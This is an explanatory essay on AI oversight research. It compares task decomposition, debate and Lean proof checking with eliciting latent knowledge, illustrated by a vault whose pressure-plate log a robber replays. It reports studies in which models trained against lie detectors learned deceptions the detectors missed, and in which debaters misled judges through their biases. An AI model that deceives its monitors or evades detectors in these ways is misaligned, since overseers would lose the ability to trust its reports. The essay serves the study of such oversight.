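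So outcome-based systems have advanced most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Those tasks don't include the thirty-year forecasts and policy questions for which Ought most wanted process-based systems. But this progress means that the cheapest way to build a strong reasoner doesn't require anyone to understand its steps, and the chess result shows that the steps can get worse while the answers get better. Both points count against the fourth premise.

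### Proofs that a computer can check

The best evidence for the premise comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems produced major proofs in a form that a computer could check from beginning to end. Such a proof is an extreme case of decomposition, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite this as 2(m + n), which is even by definition.

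One wrong step can ruin a long proof, which would make it a terrible subject for a debate with a human judge. But a computer can check a million steps for very little money, so nobody has to guess where a mistake might be. Obfuscation fails as well, because the dishonest debater who claimed that a range contained no factors would have to submit a proof, and no proof of a false claim exists.

Proof checking also removes the conflict between process and outcome. A developer can reward a model for the outcome, a proof that passes, and the model can earn the reward only if every step is right. No amount of hidden reasoning makes the theorem less certain, but the proof doesn't reveal that reasoning. If the model tried one approach first because of a pattern it had noticed in thousands of earlier theorems, the pattern remains latent knowledge.

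Few tasks are like this, because few have exact definitions and complete rules for what follows from what. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. A good researcher wouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics about subgroups and build the paper around the most surprising one, but the instructions may not mention that. Many other choices in the project have several reasonable answers, and somebody has to judge them.

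Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. In the review of iron trials, a program could check every calculation behind an average, and debaters could argue about which trials it should include. Neither could establish from the paper alone that the placebo pills contained no iron. The vault's owner has the same problem. Lean could check a proof that the diamond is on its pedestal, but the proof would have to assume that the vault's sensors are working.

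## How elicitation and decomposition support each other

A reporter should be able to supply facts such as whether the vault's sensors are working. Decomposition can't supply that fact, which seems to conflict with Ought's claim that better decomposition puts "less weight" on elicitation. But Ought also calls the two "complementary", and both descriptions can be right because they refer to different relations between decomposition and elicitation.

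### Substitutes and complements

Two methods are *substitutes* if having more of one makes the other less useful, as with an umbrella and a raincoat, and *complements* if it makes the other more useful, as with batteries and a torch.

Elicitation and decomposition are substitutes in one respect, because better elicitation reveals less when decomposition has already reduced the number of unwritten inferences. Suppose a system leaves twelve important inferences unwritten, and elicitation uncovers half of them. Raising that share to 60% would reveal another 1.2 inferences on average. If better decomposition first reduced the unwritten inferences to two, the same improvement would reveal only another 0.2.

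That calculation assumes that decomposition doesn't affect the success rate of elicitation, but the two methods may complement each other. If elicitation works better on small tasks and uncovers 80% of the two remaining inferences, an average of 0.4 inferences stay hidden, compared with 1 at the old rate. Some subtasks may also have answers that nobody can check without elicitation, in which case a developer can't rely on the decomposition until elicitation works.

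Substitution matters most for reasoning that a model could have written down, and least for stored knowledge and unfamiliar concepts.

### A leaf step that reads a tampered log

Suppose the vault's owner splits "Was the diamond on its pedestal all night?" into questions about separate records. In one leaf step, the model gets the pressure plate's log, with a reading for every second, and is asked whether the readings match the diamond's weight. It correctly answers "yes", and anyone can check that answer against the log. But a robber took the diamond at 2:10 and made the plate replay the same ten minutes of old readings until morning.

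The tiny fluctuations in the log therefore repeat exactly every 600 readings. Whether elicitation can help depends on what the model has worked out:

| Situation | Result of decomposition alone | What elicitation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices the repetition, but the question doesn't ask about it | A correct but misleading "yes" | A warning about the log, which a person can confirm |
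| The replay shows up only when someone compares the log with the room's temperature record | A "yes" from a step that never saw the temperature record | Nothing at this step, because the model has no knowledge of the replay |
| The replay leaves traces that the model recognises through physics unknown to people | A "yes" that looks right to every checker | A warning from a direct translator, but not from a human simulator |

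The methods work best together in the first case. Decomposition narrows the search to one file, elicitation indicates a problem there, and subtracting each reading from the one 600 places later confirms that the readings repeat. The owner could have asked whether the log repeats, but would have had to think of that trick first.

In the second case, splitting the task does some harm because the separate contexts that keep bias out of a step also hide the evidence from it. The owner would have to question a model that sees both records, such as the predictor that forecast what the sensors would show.

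### Checking steps and settling debates

Researchers have already built tools that use a model's internal states to check individual reasoning steps. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a language model's internal states to estimate how credible each step is as the model reasons. A system can then try several versions of a step and continue from the one the probe rates highest. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier with only two million weights that reads the activations at the boundaries between steps, so a second model doesn't have to reread the text.

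These tools estimate whether a step is correct. The "yes" about the pressure plate is correct, so they could score it highly and still miss the replay. To catch an omission, the owner needs a probe for that kind of omission or a method such as a natural language autoencoder, whose output sometimes includes information nobody asked for.

Elicitation could also settle the last question in a debate. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues imagine two AI systems debating which of two possible future people someone should trust with their decisions. The debate "bottoms out" with ELK, because each debater defends its predictions by questioning the predictive model. In the vault, one debater might cite the log as evidence that the diamond is safe, and the other might reply that the log is a replay. They could narrow their disagreement to whether anything was on the plate at 2:15, which a judge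 can't tell from the log but an honest reporter could answer.

Debate suits narrow elicitation well because the debaters break the broad question of whether a plan is good into plain questions about the world, so the reporter doesn't have to judge the plan.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) expresses a similar idea mathematically:

ε = Ψ ∘ λ̂

Here λ̂ is the AI model's internal picture of what happened, Ψ translates that picture into human concepts, and ε is what the person giving feedback then believes. With the right Ψ, the person's feedback is no longer ambiguous. But finding the right Ψ means finding the direct translator, so the equation describes what a solution to ELK would contribute but doesn't provide one.

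*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that patterns learned from many examples may be impossible to establish by deduction. Elicited facts might also help here, since a reporter could provide what the model has learned as evidence, though the judge would have to accept it without verifying it.

A reporter used in this way must be very reliable, because the debaters choose its questions. Suppose it would answer 99% of 10,000 possible questions correctly. That leaves 100 wrong answers, and a dishonest debater needs to find only one. For the same reason, errors that are rare among all possible plans become common among the plans a planner finds when it searches for ones that will be approved.

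### When to avoid training a step on results

The ELK problem is useful to someone designing a decomposed system even while it is unsolved. Christiano and colleagues think its most important lesson for methods like debate is when and why training a subtask end to end is unsafe.

Ought describes a question-answering system that is mostly decomposed but learns to use whichever search queries lead to highly rated final answers. This could go wrong on the iron question because raters see the answer and the papers it cites, but not the papers a better search would have found. A search step that avoids unfavourable trials could therefore earn good ratings, just as a vault earns good ratings for footage that hides a theft.

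Training a step on results is much safer if the step is to recognise randomised trials, because an expert can read each paper and find the right label. For each step, a designer can ask whether the person marking the results could find the truth without relying on what the system shows them. If not, the step has the same weakness as the vault.

### Better labels and harder questions

Decomposition can in turn improve the labels used to train a reporter. If debate helps people judge harder cases, the training data can include examples of tampering they would otherwise have missed.

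The evidence that debate does this is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people judged better after a debate but not after advice from a single expert, when their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. For AI judges in one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for AI judges. It also cites earlier tests in four oversight games, where every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. A reporter most needs good labels for these stronger systems.

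Decomposition also gives people more answers to compare. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two cases of tampering with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be describing what people can see.

Asking the questions in separate calls might make lying harder, as interviewing suspects in different rooms does. A result in complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems need) supports this. If one powerful but untrustworthy machine answers a checker's questions, it can work out the most convincing answers. If the checker questions two machines that can't communicate, they have to keep their answers consistent without knowing what the other has been asked, which lets the checker verify a much broader class of claims.

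Copies of a human simulator don't need to coordinate their answers, though. Each can work out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and those beliefs will mostly be consistent. Questioning copies separately is more useful against a reporter that invents a different story for each question.

Developers can also decompose the reporter's job. One reporter could answer only which locations contain diamonds, and developers could then require a general reporter to agree with it. Christiano and colleagues mention this as a way to get some benefit from answering even one question correctly. However, even a single concept can be hard to translate.

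### Less to interpret

Interpretability researchers might find a single neuron that tracks whether the diamond is in the vault. They would still have to check that it doesn't instead track whether a person would think the diamond is there, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons. This should be easier when the model is doing a short leaf step than when it is planning the vault's whole defence.

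But the network is no smaller when its task is short, so the gain is probably larger if the designer also uses a smaller model for the step. A reader of Ought's post thought modular systems might spread because developers can reuse one general vision network in many robots instead of paying to train each robot's system from scratch. If so, researchers could also reuse much of their work on interpreting that network.

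Once a probe raises an alarm, someone has to decide what to do about it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* expresses scepticism about detecting misbehaviour from a model's internals, partly because people may be unable to follow such evidence. It proposes that methods like debate could produce an explanation of what is wrong with an action. For the pressure plate, a probe score of 0.97 is hard to act on, but a person can easily compare the first 600 readings after 2:10 with the next 600 if an explanation points to them.

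### Experiments that combine the two

The closest thing to a direct test is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers split long answers from the model Gemma 3 12B into separate factual claims, about 64 per answer. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and a second estimates whether the claim is false. The researchers found this division critical to detecting false claims reliably, which is some evidence that decomposition makes elicitation work better.

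When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma reconsiders it in a separate context and can keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores provide the reward in training. The complete system, choosing the best of 32 attempts each time, reduced false claims by 58%:

| Source of the improvement | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma wrote more carefully after seeing corrections in its answer | 35 |
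| Retractions and corrections resolved false claims | 13 |
| Training made Gemma state fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |

The trained model made almost exactly as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Computing the rewards for the first 300 rounds of training cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that the same job would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

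The probes also selected better corrections than Gemma's written scores of its own attempts did. The gap was nearly 15 percentage points with 256 attempts to choose from. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about the quality of its corrections that it couldn't output when prompted. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, which may explain some of the gap.

These results are less helpful for claims nobody can look up, because Gemini produced the labels by searching the web. Even for ordinary facts, the probes missed 44% of the false claims when corrections went into the answer.

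A second line of work uses a probe to decide which answers need careful checking. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates a cheap labeller who prefers a convincing lie to the truth and an expensive one who prefers the truth. A lie detector sends suspicious answers to the expensive labeller. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks its AI whether anything unusual happened.

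In this scheme, an undetected lie earns 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, and catches every kind equally often, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is more than a third, so even a fairly poor detector should make honesty more rewarding than lying. Cundy and Gleave's detectors caught between roughly 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Yet under some conditions, more than 85% of a model's answers were deceptive after training. A detector catches some kinds of lies more often than others, and a model that tries many answers can learn which lies the detector misses. Training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the researchers kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

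In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set the detector to catch 99% of lies. After training, undetected deception was less common in larger models, falling from 34% for a model with 1 billion weights to 14% for one with 405 billion. But 14% is still high for a detector set to miss only 1% of lies. The detector also flagged too many honest answers to be practical when its training data came from a different kind of task.

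This scheme sorts answers without splitting up the task. A developer could combine it with decomposition by having the expensive labeller judge a debate. Harris and colleagues' method, which trains on evaluators of different quality, could also use debates, with longer debates serving as the better evaluators.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a debate based on facts elicited from another model, or one that combines ELK with iterated amplification. *Latent Debate* (2025) treats signals inside one model as arguments for and against a claim, but it does this to interpret the model, and no judge uses the arguments to supervise it.

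### ARC's practical advice

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had a powerful AI and far too little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. They expect a reporter that does well in training but fails on a new case to fail by telling people what those people would have believed anyway. One report of tampering is therefore more credible than reassurance from most of the reporters.

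The developers would vary the penalties, network designs and training methods. They would train some reporters on very cautious labels, and others on cases made as hard as possible for a human simulator. The labels would come from different people, who might make different mistakes, and the developers would use debate and amplification as fully as possible to improve the labellers' understanding. They would also withhold some of the data from the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably predict how much the evaluators could detect.

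Variety among reporters matters more than their number. Suppose each of ten reporters misses 30% of tampering. If they fail independently, all ten miss the same case only 0.3¹⁰ of the time, or about six times in a million. If they are all human simulators of equally informed people, they fail on the same cases, and together they still miss 30%.

More reporters also mean more false alarms. If each one independently flags 1% of good plans by mistake, ten reporters together flag 9.6% of good plans and a hundred flag 63%. Christiano and colleagues warn that their rule stops making sense if training rewards any reporter for being alarming, or for being different for its own sake.

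They thought this approach might work for ontology mismatch in practice. They expected that, without further research, it would almost certainly fail for large models that learn to run their own optimisation internally.

### Mistakes that the two share

Using both methods helps less if they fail in the same cases, which could happen because both depend on human judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which two models accuse different suspects in a detective story. Both debaters have the same evidence and may interpret it but not invent facts. If judges' biases can compromise even these debates, a debater can mislead people without stating anything false.

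Such a bias could then spread to a reporter trained on labels from these debates. If the owner later used that reporter to check a debate, its answer might match the judge's. The match would look like independent confirmation, even though both answers came from the same bias.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. That could work, but only for biases that someone has already identified.

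The models may also share blind spots. If the leaf steps, debaters and reporters all start as copies of one network, they may all overlook the same trick. In the third case in the table, a human simulator and a careful person reading the log would both accept the trick, so the owner would gain nothing by adding one to the other.

### Which problem to work on first

Christiano and colleagues noticed that people who are optimistic about AI safety seem to hold one of two hopes. The first is that ELK will be easy even for extremely intelligent AI, perhaps because reporters trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. The second is that ELK will be hard for superintelligent AI, but people can rely for a while on weaker systems that split tasks into understandable pieces. Those systems could then help solve the remaining problems.

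Everyone they had spoken to who expected ELK to be a real problem wanted it solved eventually. Leaving it unsolved would mean, for example, trusting a complicated factory built by AI in Tanzania without knowing whether it was making tiny drones to kill everyone.

Ought's position is closest to the second hope. Stuhlmüller and Byun think people are "likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, even if some outcome-based optimisation remains. The risk depends a lot on where it remains, because a single black-box predictor, like the one in Ought's business adviser, may account for most of the danger.

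One researcher became less hopeful about factored cognition after reading about ELK. He saw the ELK problem as a failure mode of the approaches he had been considering, and perhaps of factored cognition in general, and he expected to spend more time on similar problems before returning to those approaches. He had also hoped that building AI to help with safety research would go together with making AI itself safe. Without a solution to ELK, he wanted to be more careful about how and when to develop such research assistants.

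This is a serious objection to the second hope, which relies on those assistants to finish the job. The objection is strongest when an assistant recommends a safety method and people can't tell whether the method works or only appears to. It is much weaker for a proof that a computer can check or an experiment that people can repeat and understand.

The objection is a good reason to work on ELK before relying on assistants for conclusions nobody can check. It is a weaker reason to postpone decomposition, because ARC itself plans to use debate and amplification to train better reporters.
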